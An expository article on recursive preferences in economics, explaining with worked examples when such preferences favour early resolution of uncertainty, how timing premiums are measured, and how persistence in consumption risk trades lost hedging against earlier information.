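# The value of early knowledge and the motive to hedge under recursive preferences

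## What is information worth when no action depends on it?

Recursive preferences are a family of models of choice when consumption is uncertain and spread over many periods. The older standard model, discounted expected utility, adds up the expected satisfaction from each period. Recursive preferences work backwards from the last period instead, which allows two tastes that the older model rules out. A person may care when they learn about a risk and whether one bad period makes further bad periods more likely. Economists have applied these models to asset prices, saving, taxation and climate policy.

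*Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) opens with a choice between two gambles that involves both tastes. In gamble A, one toss of a fair coin next period fixes consumption at either 1 unit or 0 in every period from then on. In gamble B, a fresh toss each period fixes consumption at 1 or 0 for that period only. Over ten periods, A leaves a person with nothing half the time, while B does so about once in a thousand. Good and bad periods in B tend to offset each other, which economists here call hedging. But a person who holds A learns all their future consumption from the first toss, while a person who holds B has to wait for each period to arrive.

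### News about income and news about consumption

Most information is valuable because somebody can act on it. Suppose a person has 10 units saved and will receive either 10 more or nothing next year, with equal probability. They must divide the total between this year and next, and they value each year's consumption by its logarithm and weigh the two years equally. If they learn the outcome now, they consume 10 in each year after good news and 5 in each year after bad news. If they learn it only next year, their best choice is to consume about 6.1 now, leaving 13.9 or 3.9 for next year. They would give up about 5 percent of consumption in both years to learn the outcome early, solely because it helps them plan.

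Information has what economists call instrumental value when it can help someone make a better decision. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, gives two standard references for this idea, David Blackwell's 1953 work on comparing sources of information and a short article by Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*. Even a person with discounted expected utility wants this kind of information early.

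Gambles A and B are different because the coins determine consumption itself. All saving, borrowing and insuring has happened before any coin is tossed, so nothing remains to plan. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, stress the same point about their example, in which a coin decides whether consumption will be high or low from period 2 onwards and the only choice is whether to toss it in period 1 or period 2. News about future consumption that cannot change any action is non-instrumental information. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, describe a taste for or against such information as "pure psychic".

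*The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) describes a doctoral student about to leave for a fully paid month in France. The student's exams have been graded but the results have not been announced, and the student may learn the grade before leaving or on returning. Some people would want to know before leaving, others would rather wait, and neither choice looks irrational. In a second version, the student has a job offer from one of two equally attractive schools and does not yet know which. Indifference to timing seems much more natural in this case. On this view, the thing people care about learning early is how well off they will be.

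One objection is that news that seems useless may be useful to the person who wants it. Epstein and colleagues attribute to Kreps and Porteus, the founders of the theory, the suggestion that a ranking of consumption streams could reflect a planning problem that the model leaves out. For example, if the student can spend the month in France either relaxing or looking for other work, knowing the grade early helps them choose. Epstein and colleagues find this plausible in principle, but they want a more concrete story before accepting that it could justify paying a lot for early news. The two kinds of value can therefore be clearly separated only when the description of consumption covers everything the person still has to decide.

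### Why the standard model is indifferent

Discounted expected utility gives non-instrumental information no value at all, and it gives hedging across periods no value either. Write c₀, c₁ and c₂ for consumption at three dates, u for the utility of one period's consumption, E for the expected value, and β for the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets the weight of the next period relative to this one. The model values a gamble at

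V = E[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂)]

 = E u(c₀) + βE u(c₁) + β²E u(c₂).

Each term in the second line depends only on the probabilities of consumption at a single date. Correlation between c₁ and c₂ has no effect, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are correlated. The date at which the person learns c₂ has no effect either, because averaging over the remaining uncertainty after each possible piece of news, and then over the news, gives the same overall average. A and B both offer even odds of 1 or 0 at every later date, so the model ranks them equally.

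Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, separated these two indifferences by adding a third programme. It uses independent coins, as B does, but the person sees the result of every toss in the first risky period, as in A. It therefore differs from A only in correlation and from B only in timing. Duffie and Epstein thought that introspection made neither indifference compelling. Diversification is a reason to prefer independent tosses to a single one, though they allowed that a person might dislike consumption that jumps up and down. They saw arguments for both earlier and later knowledge.

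Anderson (2004), in *The dynamics of risk-sensitive allocations*, traced the indifference to a single assumption, that people with additive preferences are risk-neutral about future utility. They may strongly dislike risk to consumption within a period, but they value a future worth 5 units of utility for certain the same as an even chance of 10 or 0. Gamble A spreads total future utility much more widely than gamble B does, and only someone who dislikes that spread has a reason to hedge.

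### Recording when the news arrives

A model of these tastes must track when information arrives, which a list of possible consumption paths and their probabilities does not do. Stanca illustrates this with an example in which consumption is 1 today, 5 next period, and either 10 or 0 with equal odds in the last period.

```
Early toss                      Late toss

       ½ --- 5 --- 10                      ½ --- 10
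1 ---<                          1 --- 5 ---<
       ½ --- 5 --- 0                       ½ --- 0
```

In both trees, consumption follows the path 1, 5, 10 or the path 1, 5, 0, each with probability one half. In the left tree, the branches divide before the person consumes the 5, so they already know whether 10 or 0 comes next. In the right tree, they don't yet know this when they consume the 5. Chew and Epstein point out that expected utility depends only on the joint distribution of consumption across dates. That distribution is the same in both trees.

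*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for choices that do distinguish between such trees, which are called temporal lotteries. In the last period, a temporal lottery is an amount of consumption. In any earlier period, it is a pair (c, m), where c is consumption now and m is a probability distribution over the temporal lotteries that may start next period. Gambles A and B are both temporal lotteries, but A's tree divides only once, at the toss, while every branch of B's tree divides at every date.

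### Valuing a tree from the end backwards

The recursion starts at the last date, where nothing remains uncertain and the value of consuming c is u(c). One period earlier, the person faces a set of possible future values, each with a probability. The person has to reduce these to a single number before adding it to the utility of present consumption.

That number is a certainty equivalent, the sure value that the person likes as much as the risky one. To compute it, we apply an increasing function φ to each possible future value, take the expectation, and undo φ. If the future is worth 8 or 2 with equal odds and φ is the logarithm, the average of log 8 and log 2 is log 4, so the certainty equivalent is 4, one below the mean of 5. A sure value is its own certainty equivalent, so Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, read the gap between the certainty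 equivalent and the mean as the effect of risk. A concave φ, one that flattens as it rises, puts the certainty equivalent below the mean.

Discounting this number and adding the utility of present consumption gives the whole formula:

V = u(c) + β φ⁻¹(E φ(V next)).

Preferences of this form are called recursive, or Kreps–Porteus, preferences. The function u governs how willingly a person shifts consumption between periods when there is no risk, which economists measure by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS). The discount factor β represents impatience, and the risk adjustment φ represents the attitude to risk about future utility. In the standard model, the curvature of u determines attitudes both to risk and to shifting consumption over time, so anyone who dislikes risk must also dislike uneven consumption over time. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion,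 and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, developed recursive preferences largely to break that link. If φ is a straight line, the certainty equivalent is the mean and the preferences reduce to discounted expected utility.

Valuing a tree backwards also keeps a person's plans consistent, meaning that they already prefer today any continuation they will prefer tomorrow. Chew and Epstein proved that, given a technical continuity condition, consistency and indifference to timing together imply expected utility. Anyone who keeps consistent plans but departs from expected utility must therefore sometimes care about timing. Whether they prefer earlier knowledge depends on φ and β together.

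### Measuring the curvature of φ

Two indices from the ordinary theory of risk describe the shape of φ. Absolute risk aversion is A(x) = −φ″(x)/φ′(x), and relative risk aversion is R(x) = xA(x), where x is an amount of utility rather than money. Stanca's results depend on how these indices change as x grows. If A never rises, φ has decreasing absolute risk aversion (DARA), and a better-off person would give up no more utility than a worse-off one to avoid a risk of a given size. If R never falls, φ has increasing relative risk aversion (IRRA), and a better-off person would give up at least as large a share of utility to avoid a risk proportional to it. Both definitions include the case where the index is constant.

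Applied work relies mostly on two forms of φ. Epstein–Zin preferences combine

u(c) = c^ρ/ρ and φ(x) = (1/α)(ρx)^(α/ρ),

where ρ lies between 0 and 1, and α is not zero and no greater than ρ. The EIS is 1/(1 − ρ). Differentiating φ gives A(x) = (1 − α/ρ)/x, so that R is constant at 1 − α/ρ.

R is easy to confuse with the risk aversion that economists normally report for an Epstein–Zin investor. That number is 1 − α, and it measures aversion to gambles over wealth that are settled in one instant. The two differ because R measures only the curvature that φ adds to u, which vanishes when α = ρ. Putting u(c) into φ combines the curvature of both functions and gives c^α/α, the familiar utility function with relative risk aversion 1 − α over consumption. The difference can be large. Epstein and colleagues examine investors with an EIS of 1.5 and a risk aversion over wealth of 10, values that are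 common in finance. These imply ρ = 1/3 and α = −9, and so R = 28.

The other common form is the multiplier preferences of Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, which use φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ) with θ > 0. A is constant at 1/θ, while R equals x/θ and rises in proportion to utility. A smaller θ means more aversion to risk. Anderson's "risk-sensitive" preferences are the same, but write −1/θ as a negative parameter σ.

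The certainty equivalents of three even-odds risks show how the two forms differ. The logarithm represents the Epstein–Zin form, as its limiting case at R = 1, and the multiplier column uses θ = 4.

| Future utility | Mean | Certainty equivalent, φ = log | Certainty equivalent, multiplier φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 2 | 5 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| 18 or 12 | 15 | 14.70 | 13.97 |
| 16 or 4 | 10 | 8.00 | 6.58 |

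The second risk adds 10 to both outcomes of the first. The logarithm's deduction from the mean falls from 1 to 0.30, while the multiplier form's stays at 1.03. The third risk doubles both outcomes of the first. The logarithm's deduction stays at 20 percent of the mean, while the multiplier form's rises from 21 percent to 34 percent. So both forms satisfy DARA and IRRA, with relative risk aversion exactly constant under the logarithm and absolute risk aversion exactly constant under the multiplier form.

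### Gamble B by hand

A version of gamble B with two risky periods shows how the recursion works. Let u(c) = c, β = 1 and φ = log, and let each toss pay 2 or 1, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. A discount factor of 1 is fine when the horizon is finite. Without risk, the person would then care only about total consumption, not its timing. Consumption in the opening period is certain and adds the same amount to every gamble, so we can leave it out of the sum.

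The calculation works backward from the last toss, whose certainty equivalent is the square root of 2 × 1, or about 1.41, whatever happened before it. A person who receives 2 on the first toss therefore has a value of 2 + 1.41 = 3.41, and one who receives 1 has a value of 2.41. Before the first toss these two values are equally likely, and their certainty equivalent is the square root of 3.41 × 2.41, or about 2.87. The expected total is 3, so risk lowers the value by about 0.13 units of consumption. This reduction comes entirely from the curvature of φ, since the same two steps with a linear φ give exactly 3.

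## When do recursive preferences favour early knowledge?

Suppose a person will consume 1.5 units next period and either 2 or 1 units, with equal odds, in the period after. As in the calculation for gamble B, let u(c) = c, β = 1 and φ = log. The person can learn the second amount before or after consuming the first.

If they learn it afterwards, they still face an even chance of 2 or 1 while consuming the 1.5. That chance is again worth 1.414, so the whole gamble is worth 2.914. If they learn it beforehand, they begin the period with a total of 3.5 or 2.5, and the certainty equivalent is the square root of 3.5 × 2.5, or 2.958. The expected total is 3 in both cases. Risk lowers the gamble's value by 0.042 when the news comes early and by 0.086 when it comes late, so this person wants to know early.

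### Convexity in the probabilities

Kreps and Porteus found the general rule behind this example. Fix consumption c in the period in between, and let d be the expected value of φ(V next) given what the person knows in that period. Since d is an expectation, it is linear in the probabilities of what follows. The value of reaching that period, put through φ, is

W(d) = φ(u(c) + βφ⁻¹(d)).

Putting the value through φ makes the comparison simple, because a person looking ahead to that period averages exactly this quantity.

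Suppose the news may take several forms, each leading to its own d. With early news, the person averages W over the possible values of d. With late news, they don't know during the period which d applies, so they average the values of d first and apply W to the result. The average of a convex function over several points is at least as large as the function's value at the average point (Jensen's inequality), so early news is better whenever W is convex. Late news is better if W is concave, and the person is indifferent if W is a straight line, as Chew and Epstein put it in restating the result. In the example, W(d) = log(1.5 + eᵈ), which is convex.

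The same reasoning applies to partial news. Suppose that before consuming the 1.5 the person hears a forecast that is right three times in four. The gamble is then worth 2.925, which is more than with no forecast but less than with full knowledge. Grant, Kajii and Polak (1998), in *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, study this kind of comparison with two-stage lotteries. The first stage gives a message, and the second gives the outcome, with odds that depend on the message. David Blackwell's order ranks one source of messages above another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Someone who likes information for its own sake ranks two-stage lotteries in the same order.

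Grant and his co-authors draw an analogy between information and risk. Without a forecast, the probability of the good outcome stays at 50 percent. The three-in-four forecast moves it to 75 or 25 percent, and full knowledge moves it to 100 or 0. The average is 50 percent in each case, but better information spreads the probabilities more widely, much as a riskier gamble spreads the possible payoffs. A person whose W is convex likes that spread, just as someone with a convex utility for money likes gambling.

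Grant, Kajii and Polak's 1998 paper drops both recursion and expected utility. Keeping recursion leaves much less room to depart from expected utility. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non‐expected Utility Models* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 2000) considers the two most common alternatives to expected utility, betweenness and rank dependence. It shows that the recursive versions of both almost reduce to Kreps–Porteus preferences if people at least weakly prefer early resolution.

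### A test on φ

Differentiating W shows when it is convex. Let x = φ⁻¹(d) be the certainty equivalent of the future and y = u(c) the utility consumed in between. The slope of W is

W′(d) = βφ′(βx + y) / φ′(x).

W is convex if this slope never falls as d rises, or equivalently as x rises. The slope is positive, so it moves in the same direction as its logarithm. The derivative of that logarithm with respect to x is A(x) − βA(βx + y). The person therefore weakly prefers early resolution of every risk if and only if

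βA(βx + y) ≤ A(x) for all x and y.

Stanca credits this test to Strzalecki, and takes the difference between the two sides as a local measure of how strong the taste is:

ER(x, y) = A(x) − βA(βx + y).

For a small risk, ER is proportional to the gain from learning early. If future utility has mean x and a small variance s², risk lowers its certainty equivalent by about ½A(x)s². A person who learns late discounts this reduction, so they lose about ½βA(x)s². A person who learns early faces the risk in discounted future utility plus y, which has mean βx + y and variance β²s², so they lose about ½β²A(βx + y)s². The gain from learning early is therefore about ½βs² × ER(x, y). In the example this is 0.042, close to the exact gain of 0.044.

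The preference for early knowledge therefore has two sources. Discounting shrinks the risk before the person assesses it, and consumption in between may make them more tolerant of it. The standard models combine these sources differently.

| Risk adjustment φ | A(x) | ER(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 1/θ | (1 − β)/θ |
| Epstein–Zin | (1 − α/ρ)/x | y(1 − α/ρ)/(x(βx + y)) |

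If φ is linear, a person is indifferent to timing, as in the standard model. With multiplier preferences, only discounting affects the preference over timing, because a higher base does not change absolute risk aversion. At β = 1, a person with these preferences dislikes risk but does not care when it resolves.

Epstein–Zin preferences favour early knowledge only if there is some consumption in between. If y were zero, discounting would shrink the risk and the resulting loss of value in the same proportion, and ER would be zero at every β. In the example, replacing the 1.5 with zero makes both versions worth 1.414. Replacing it with 10 makes the early version worth 11.489 and the late version worth 11.414, so early news removes 0.075 of the 0.086 that risk would otherwise take off their value.

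In the Epstein–Zin case, the sign of ER depends on 1 − α/ρ, which is positive when α is less than ρ. Risk aversion over wealth is 1 − α and 1/EIS is 1 − ρ, so this condition means that risk aversion exceeds 1/EIS, which is how Epstein and colleagues state it. The same condition applies when the EIS is 1 or less, outside the range of ρ used so far. At an EIS of exactly 1, u is the logarithm and φ takes the multiplier form −exp(αx), so ER is −α(1 − β), which is positive when risk aversion exceeds 1. An investor with an EIS of 1.5 prefers early news if their risk aversion is above 0.67. An investor with an EIS of 0.5 and a risk aversion of 1.5 prefers later news, because 1/EIS is 2.

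Choosing the EIS and risk aversion therefore also fixes the attitude to timing. Kubler and colleagues consider this a weakness of the model, because one cannot vary the attitude to timing while holding the other two constant. Strzalecki notes that when such a model explains asset prices, one can attribute its success either to the gap between risk aversion and 1/EIS or to the preference for early resolution, and that the choice is largely a matter of interpretation.

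The two-period example overstates how much one period's delay matters over a long horizon. In that example, early news removed about half the cost of risk. In general, the share of a small risk's cost that early news removes is ER(x, y)/A(x), which is y/(βx + y) for Epstein–Zin preferences. If consumption is steady and the horizon is infinite, x equals y/(1 − β), and the share falls to 1 − β, the same as for multiplier preferences. With a monthly β of 0.998, hearing the news one month sooner removes 0.2 percent of the cost, and hearing it ten years sooner removes about 21 percent.

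### Liking information at every discount factor

Whether a person passes the test can depend on the discount factor β, which measures impatience rather than attitude to risk. Stanca therefore asks for which φ a person likes information at every β up to 1. At β = 1, the test becomes A(x + y) ≤ A(x) for all positive x and y, which means that absolute risk aversion never rises (DARA).

The same test implies more than Stanca's proposition states. In his setting utility can be any positive number, so y can be as close to zero as we like, and the test then requires βA(βx) ≤ A(x). Multiplying both sides by x gives R(βx) ≤ R(x) for every β up to 1. Relative risk aversion therefore never falls as x rises, which is IRRA. Letting β approach zero while y stays fixed also shows that A cannot be negative, so φ is concave.

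These conditions are also sufficient. DARA ensures that βA(βx + y) is at most βA(βx), and IRRA ensures that βA(βx) is at most A(x). The argument that IRRA is necessary depends on consumption in between being able to yield almost no utility. If y has a positive lower bound, a φ that violates IRRA may still favour information at every β.

The function A(x) = 1/x² satisfies DARA but not IRRA, since R(x) = 1/x falls as x grows. At β = 1, someone with this A always wants early news. At β = 0.5, with x = 1 and y = 0.1, the left side of the test is 0.5/0.36, or about 1.39, and the right side is 1, so they would rather learn late. Discounting makes the risk smaller, but it also moves them to a lower level of utility, where they mind proportional risks much more.

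If utility can also be negative, as when u is the logarithm, the test is harder to pass even at a single β. For any x, βx + y can then equal any number, depending on y, so β times the highest value of A must not exceed the lowest value of A. Strzalecki states this condition as a band within which A must stay. With β = 0.998, the band is 0.2 percent wide, so little besides multiplier preferences passes the test.

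### Putting a price on early news

The timing premium is the share of consumption a person would give up to learn early. In the example, the value is 2.958 with full early knowledge and 2.914 with late knowledge. With φ = log and u(c) = c, cutting consumption in those two periods by some percentage cuts the value by the same percentage. The timing premium is therefore 1 − 2.914/2.958, or about 1.5 percent.

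Chew and Epstein measure the premium in probabilities instead. They ask what chance of the better outcome a coin tossed late would need for the person to like it as much as a coin tossed early with a given chance. Here, the person likes a fair coin tossed early as much as a coin tossed late with a 54.4 percent chance of the better outcome.

Stanca gives an approximation that connects the premium to ER. A person will consume k for certain and then H or L with equal odds, where H is the larger. Before consuming k they hear a forecast that is right with probability q, and the premium is what they would pay to replace it with full knowledge. When q is close to 1 and u(c) = c, the premium is approximately

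K(1 − q) × ∫ from L to H of [φ′(k + βz)/φ′(z)] ER(z, k) dz,

where K is a positive constant. The integral adds up the values of ER over the range of possible outcomes, with positive weights, so a higher ER anywhere in that range raises the premium.

The integral comes from the slope of W. A small forecast error moves some probability from the good outcome to the bad one after good news, and from the bad to the good after bad news. The loss depends on how much steeper W is at the good end than at the bad end, and ER measures how fast the slope changes between the two.

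In the example, the approximation gives a premium of 0.30 percent when the forecast is right 95 percent of the time, compared with an exact figure of 0.28 percent. The approximation is poor for bad forecasts. If the forecast is no better than a coin toss, the approximation gives 3.0 percent, twice the true premium.

### Is the taste reasonable?

These calculations do not include the comfort of knowing or the strain of waiting. Economists who use the model still have to explain why a sensible person would prefer early news.

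One defence appeals to plans that the model leaves out, as in the case of the student who could use the month in France to look for work. Ergin and Sarver (2015) develop this idea furthest in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*. They consider someone who can neither save nor borrow and who may be promoted in a few years, with a large rise in salary. This person cannot spend the rise in advance, but early news would still help them choose durable goods that suit a richer or poorer future, or prepare mentally for it. An economist who sees only income and spending would mistake the wish for early news for a taste for information itself.

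Their theorem shows that anyone whose preference for early resolution satisfies the axioms behaves as if they choose a hidden action after the early news and before the rest of the uncertainty resolves, to maximise expected payoff net of the action's cost.

Such a representation exists because W is convex. For a fixed action, expected payoff is linear in the probabilities. The payoff from choosing the best action at each set of probabilities is therefore the highest of many straight lines, which is a convex curve. Conversely, any smooth convex curve is the highest of its tangent lines, so we can treat each tangent as an action. In the example, the tangents to W have a slope of 0.57 after good news and 0.40 after bad news. A person who must wait has to use a single line in both cases, with a slope of 0.49.

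The construction works for such a wide class of preferences that its existence is no evidence of a real hidden action behind them. It also cannot explain a preference for late news, because being able to adapt an action to the news is never a reason to prefer not knowing it. Epstein and colleagues leave open whether this line of work will help judge how large a timing premium is plausible.

The nature of the hidden action can matter in practice. Ergin and Sarver discuss a system that assigns students to schools based on the rankings they submit. One student may want an early result in order to buy a house near their assigned school, and running the same procedure sooner would help. Another may want to avoid the effort of comparing schools that turn out to be unavailable. Running the procedure sooner would not help this student, who needs to see the other students' rankings before submitting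 their own.

Anxiety is a more direct reason for wanting to know, but it fits badly with recursive preferences because it can make a person's later choice conflict with their plan. Worry is plausibly worse when the wait is longer. Suppose a gamble pays out in a year, and consumption until then is fixed. A person who dreads a year of uncertainty may prefer a modest sure payment to the gamble. On the last day, with almost no waiting left, the same person may prefer the gamble.

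Recursive preferences rule out this reversal because they value today's options using the same function that will rank the remaining options on the last day. Epstein and colleagues credit this argument to Grant and colleagues (2000), Caplin and Leahy (2001) and Epstein (2008). Anxiety can still be a reasonable motive, but a model in which worry grows with the wait has to let people change their minds. Epstein and colleagues conclude that if people who judge timing premiums by introspection think partly of their anxiety, they will say they would pay more for early news than a recursive model can justify.

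## Why does persistent risk remove hedging and add information?

Gamble A offers no hedging, but its first toss reveals more than gamble B's. To study hedging alone, we have to compare equally informative gambles.

### Hedging on its own

Suppose one toss of a fair coin settles consumption in two future periods. In the persistent lottery, heads gives 2 in both periods and tails gives 1 in both. In the offsetting lottery, heads gives 2 and then 1, while tails gives 1 and then 2. Both lotteries offer even odds of 2 or 1 in each period, and in both the person knows both amounts after the toss. The lotteries differ only in how consumption is correlated across the two periods.

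As in the earlier examples, let u(c) = c, β = 1 and φ = log. The persistent lottery gives a total of 4 or 2, so its value is the square root of 8, about 2.828. The offsetting lottery gives a total of 3 whichever way the coin lands, so it is worth 3. Since the timing of the news is the same for both lotteries, the whole difference of 0.172 comes from hedging.

Stanca calls a preference for the offsetting lottery intertemporal hedging, and shows that it is equivalent to φ being concave. To see why, let a be the utility of the higher consumption level and b the utility of the lower one. The persistent lottery gives total utility (1 + β)a or (1 + β)b with even odds, and the offsetting lottery gives a + βb or b + βa with even odds. Both have the same mean, but the persistent totals lie (1 + β)(a − b)/2 from it and the offsetting totals only (1 − β)(a − b)/2, so anyone with a concave φ weakly prefers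 the offsetting lottery.

Conversely, the person prefers the offsetting lottery for every a and b only if φ is concave. If φ curves upwards anywhere, we can choose a and b close enough together that all four totals fall in that region, and the person then prefers the wider spread.

For small risks, the value of hedging in this comparison is about ½βA(a − b)², where A is evaluated at the mean total. In the example, A is 1/3, so the formula gives 0.167, close to the exact value of 0.172.

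### An old idea with several names

Economists studied this taste before they had recursive preferences. When one toss settles consumption at both dates, c₁ and c₂ can be treated as two goods in a bundle, and the person maximises the expected value of φ(u(c₁) + βu(c₂)). Stanca traces the subject to research on risk aversion with several goods that Kihlstrom and Mirman began in 1974, and lists a 1952 work by Bruno de Finetti as a forerunner.

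In this setting, a person wants to hedge if having more of one good makes an extra unit of the other less valuable. For the function above, the cross-derivative is βφ″u′(c₁)u′(c₂), with φ″ evaluated at total utility. It is negative when φ is strictly concave and zero when φ is linear, as in discounted expected utility.

Scott Richard called the property multivariate risk aversion in 1975. Epstein and Tanny, in *Increasing Generalized Correlation* (1980), called it correlation aversion and defined a basic step that makes two variables more correlated. Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Rey, in *Some consequences of correlation aversion in decision science*, define correlation-averse people as those who dislike that step. Duffie and Epstein brought the question into the theory of recursive preferences in 1992 by comparing one coin with many.

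Bommier (2007), in *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion*, showed that an index of the taste for hedging depends in a simple way on the gap between relative risk aversion and 1/EIS, both of which economists already measured. The Epstein–Zin form has the same feature, since its φ is strictly concave exactly when risk aversion exceeds 1/EIS. That is also the condition for wanting early news, so in this model anyone who has a taste for hedging also wants early news, and vice versa.

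The term "intertemporal hedging" comes from Asen Kochov, who studied choices in which people do not know the odds. His *Time and No Lotteries* (2015) assumes that people benefit more from smoothing consumption across states of the world than from smoothing it across time. The persistent lottery above is smooth across time, because both periods pay the same, while the offsetting lottery is smooth across states, because heads and tails give the same total.

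Kochov treats this preference as a sign of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, so a taste for hedging does not prove that φ is concave. Kochov (2015) points out a third possible cause in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*. People hedge if they become more impatient when their consumption is high, because they give the next period less weight after a good period and so would rather not have two good periods in a row.

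Kochov proposes distinguishing ambiguity aversion from changing impatience by looking at uncertainty about when a person will receive a fixed amount, such as a tax refund that could arrive in any of several months. Ambiguity aversion can explain why someone would hedge to reduce this uncertainty, but changing impatience cannot.

"Correlation aversion" has two meanings. Epstein and Tanny use it for a dislike of correlation alone, as does Bommier. Stanca uses it for a dislike of adding persistence to independent risks, which reduces hedging but also brings earlier information. A concave φ guarantees aversion in the first sense but not in the second, because the gain from information may exceed the loss of hedging.

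### Raising persistence one step at a time

Stanca adapts Epstein and Tanny's basic step to consumption over time. The adapted step takes probability ε from each of the two paths on which consumption switches between two chosen levels, and adds ε to each of the two paths on which consumption stays at one level. The table shows the probability of each path when the levels are 2 and 1.

| First period, second period | Independent | Step of ε = 0.1 | Step of ε = 0.25 |
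|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The odds within each period stay even. The chance of 2 in the second period stays at 50 percent because the path 2, 2 gains the probability that the path 1, 2 loses. But the chance of a second 2 after a first 2 rises from 50 percent to 70 percent with the smaller step, and to 100 percent with the larger one. The last column shows the persistent lottery.

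When the odds are uneven, the same step changes beliefs more after the rarer outcome. Suppose each period has an 80 percent chance of being good and the two periods start out independent. A step of ε = 0.08 raises the chance of a good second period to 90 percent after a good first period and lowers it to 40 percent after a bad one. The overall chance of a good second period remains 80 percent.

One lottery is more persistent than another if a finite number of these steps turns the second into the first.

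### Consumption as a forecast

In the earlier examples of partial news, a person heard a forecast that was separate from their consumption. In Stanca's lotteries, first-period consumption is the forecast. To compare two such forecasts, we write the second-period odds as a matrix, with a row for each first-period outcome (2, then 1) and a column for each second-period outcome in the same order.

```
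 Independent        Weights        Persistent

 [ ½   ½ ]         [ ½   ½ ]       [ 1   0 ]
 [ ½   ½ ]    =    [ ½   ½ ]   ×   [ 0   1 ]
```

The matrix of weights mixes the rows of the persistent matrix. The top row of the weight matrix puts half the weight on "certainly 2" and half on "certainly 1", which gives an even chance of 2 or 1. A person who owned the persistent lottery would hold this belief if they saw an unrelated coin toss instead of their first-period consumption.

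Economists call this kind of mixing garbling. One lottery is a garbling of another if such weights turn the second lottery's matrix into the first's. The weights must also be consistent with the probabilities of the first-period outcomes, as they are here. Stanca calls a lottery more informative than its garbling if first-period consumption has the same probabilities in both.

Intermediate levels of persistence work the same way. Suppose consumption stays the same with probability 90 percent in one lottery and 70 percent in another. The 70 percent lottery is a garbling of the 90 percent one, with weights of ¾ and ¼, since ¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.7. It is as informative as hearing the first outcome of the 90 percent lottery from someone who misreports it one time in four.

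Stanca's Proposition 3 establishes the general link between persistence and information, starting from independent risks with the same odds in both periods. In the case of two consumption levels, let p be the chance of the higher level. After a step of ε, the chance of the higher level in the second period is p + ε/p following a high first period and p − ε/(1 − p) following a low one. A larger ε moves both chances further from p, so the chances under a smaller ε are weighted averages of those under a larger one.

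With any number of consumption levels, first-period consumption is more informative about the second period when risk is persistent than when it is independent. Under independence, the second-period odds after every first outcome are the overall odds, which are the same odds someone would have if they ignored the first outcome of a persistent lottery.

The proposition also ranks persistent lotteries against each other, but this ranking needs a restriction. Stanca's proof applies both steps to the same pair of consumption levels, and the ranking can fail when the pairs differ. Suppose consumption is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and is initially independent across periods. After a step of 1/9 between levels 1 and 2, a 2 is never followed by a 1. It is followed by another 2 with probability 2/3 and by a 3 with probability 1/3.

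A further step of 1/18 between levels 2 and 3 changes those last two probabilities to 5/6 and 1/6. No mixture of rows in the new matrix can reproduce the old probabilities, because a mixture that leaves no chance of a 1 can use only the row for a first-period 2, and that row has changed. The second step therefore makes the lottery more persistent but not more informative in this sense.

Neither order ranks every pair of lotteries, so both are partial orders. Steps that raise persistence do not change the odds within each period, so the persistence order cannot rank two lotteries whose odds differ in either period. The example with three levels shows that the informativeness order can also fail to rank two lotteries with the same odds.

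The two orders can also rank lotteries in opposite ways. A step of 0.25 from the offsetting lottery produces independent risks, which are more persistent but less informative. In the offsetting lottery, the person can work out the second amount from the first, but when the risks are independent, seeing the first doesn't help them predict the second. Another step of 0.25 produces the persistent lottery and restores full information. More persistence adds information only if the risks start out independent or already persistent, which is why Stanca defines correlation aversion from an independent starting point.

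### Measuring the two forces separately

We can separate the two effects with a lottery like Duffie and Epstein's third programme, where consumption in one period is independent of consumption in the other but both amounts are revealed at the first date. Stanca's class of lotteries excludes this one, because two people who both consume 2 in the first period may know different things about the second.

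With payoffs of 2 and 1, this lottery gives a total of 4 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability 1/4. When φ = log, its value is the fourth root of 4 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 2.913. The table compares this lottery with the others.

| Lottery | Correlation between periods | When the person learns the second amount | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | −1 | First date | 3.000 |
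| Independent, early news | 0 | First date | 2.913 |
| Independent, gradual news | 0 | Second date | 2.871 |
| Persistent | 1 | First date | 2.828 |

We can split the change from independent, gradual risks to persistent ones into two steps. Learning both amounts at the first date adds 0.042, and losing the hedge then takes away 0.085. The person is worse off by 0.043 overall, because the information makes up for only about half of the lost hedging. These figures are for one φ and one pair of payoffs, and other choices would change the balance between the two effects.

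The effects of lost hedging and information also grow at different rates as persistence rises. Suppose consumption stays the same with probability 75 percent, which gives a correlation of one half. The value is then 2.839, so the first half of the increase in persistence causes about three quarters of the total fall in value. To split this fall between the two effects, we again calculate what the lottery would be worth if the person learned both amounts at the first date. Lost hedging lowers the value by 0.043, half of its full effect, while information raises it by only 0.011, about a quarter of its full effect.

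The covariance between the two periods determines the loss of hedging, and it is proportional to the correlation r. The first outcome resolves a share r² of the second period's variance. A weak correlation therefore removes some hedging, but the person learns very little about the second period from the first outcome.

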